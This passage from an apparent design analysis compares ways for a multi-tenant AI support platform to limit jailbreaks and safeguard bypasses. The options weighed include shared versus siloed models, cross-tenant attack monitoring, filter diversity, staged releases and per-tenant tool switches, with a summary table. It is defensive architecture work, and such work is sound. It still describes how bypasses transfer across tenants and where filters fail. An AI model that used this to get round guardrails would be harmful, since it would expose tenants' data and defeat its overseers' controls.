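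Maintaining the switches takes more work as the platform grows. A platform with 1,000 tenants and ten tools has 10,000 settings, and a careless default could turn on the refund tool for hundreds of tenants who never asked for it. Leaving risky tools off until a tenant requests them would make such mistakes less harmful.

### The case for one shared service

The best reply to the monoculture argument is that a shared service is easier to monitor and repair. Separate copies also protect tenants less than the argument suggests if they all run the same software, because they share the same flaws. Geer and colleagues were worried about dependence on one vendor's system, and running more copies of that system would not reduce the dependence.

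Suppose every tenant has the same flaw and Larkdesk learns of it today. If its 1,000 tenants share a pool, Larkdesk might repair the flaw for all of them in one day, resulting in 1,000 tenant-days of exposure. If each tenant had its own silo and Larkdesk took an average of 30 days to update each one, the exposure would be 30,000 tenant-days. Good automation would narrow the gap, but AWS lists the ability to update every tenant in one operation among the main advantages of a pool.

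When tenants share a service, the vendor can repair it for all of them at once. Atlassian fixed Rovo's link flaw this way for all its cloud customers, while companies running their own copies of Dify had to install its repairs themselves. Shared filters have the same advantage. AWS automatically updates the models behind Bedrock's guardrails to address new attacks, so a jailbreak first tried on one tenant may lead to better protection for the others.

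A pool also makes attacks easier to notice. If someone tries the same strange message on 30 tenants, one monitoring system can connect the attempts, whereas 30 separate systems might each record only one strange message. AWS lists the extra work of combining such records as a disadvantage of silos.

But a central repair begins only when the company in charge decides to make one, and Atlassian took eight months over the link flaw. Central control also lets a single decision cut everyone off, as the Fable 5 order did.

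Better monitoring might lower the chance that all the tenants fail together from 1% a year to 0.2%. The average number of failures would then drop from 10 a year to 2, but Larkdesk could still lose all 1,000 tenants at once. Whether it should accept that risk depends on whether it can make tenants fail independently. Separate databases and sandboxes do this for stored data by stopping one tenant's breach from reaching the next. Separate copies of a model do not make jailbreaks independent, so using them would make repairs harder for very little benefit.

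On balance, Larkdesk would probably do best to share the model and its safeguards but keep each tenant's data, sandbox and credentials separate. It could add a tested fallback from a second provider and keep risky tools off by default. The table compares the options for 1,000 tenants:

| Option | Same bypass works for every tenant | Bypass reaches another tenant's data | Response cuts everyone off | Main cost |
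|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full silo for each tenant | No protection if the weights are the same | Strong, except where silos share tools such as logs | Helps only if the provider accounts are separate too | Perhaps $20 million for equipment, and 1,000 systems to run |
| Bridge, with separate data and sandboxes | No protection | Strong for the separated parts | No protection | More storage and idle sandboxes |
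| Twenty stamps of 50 tenants | No protection if the weights are the same | At most 49 other tenants | Limits faults in the platform's own software | Twenty systems to run |
| Provider accounts owned by tenants | No protection | Separates data held at the provider | Limits a suspension to one tenant, but not the withdrawal of a model | Work for each tenant, and credentials to protect |
| Different settings on one vendor's filters | Little protection against a well-disguised attack | Weak | No protection | About 50–100 milliseconds for each check |
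| Filters from different vendors | Uncertain, because nobody has published how often they fail together | Weak | Limits an outage of one filter, if requests stop when it fails | Several contracts, and more false alarms if stacked |
| Two models for separate groups | An average of 750 tenants for each bypass at 50% transfer | No protection | Limits the loss of one model to 500 tenants | Twice the testing, and more models to attack |
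| Fallback to another provider | May add exposure to a second model's bypasses | No protection | Strong if there is enough capacity | Reserved capacity and regular tests |
| Staged releases | An average of 280 tenants for a new weakness in the example | Limits new flaws if platform software is staged too | Tenants on the old version keep working | Slower upgrades, and two versions to maintain |
| Switches for each tenant's tools | Limits what a bypass can do, but not forbidden text | Strong if the data is reachable only through a disabled tool | Lets the platform disable one tool or tenant | Thousands of settings to maintain |
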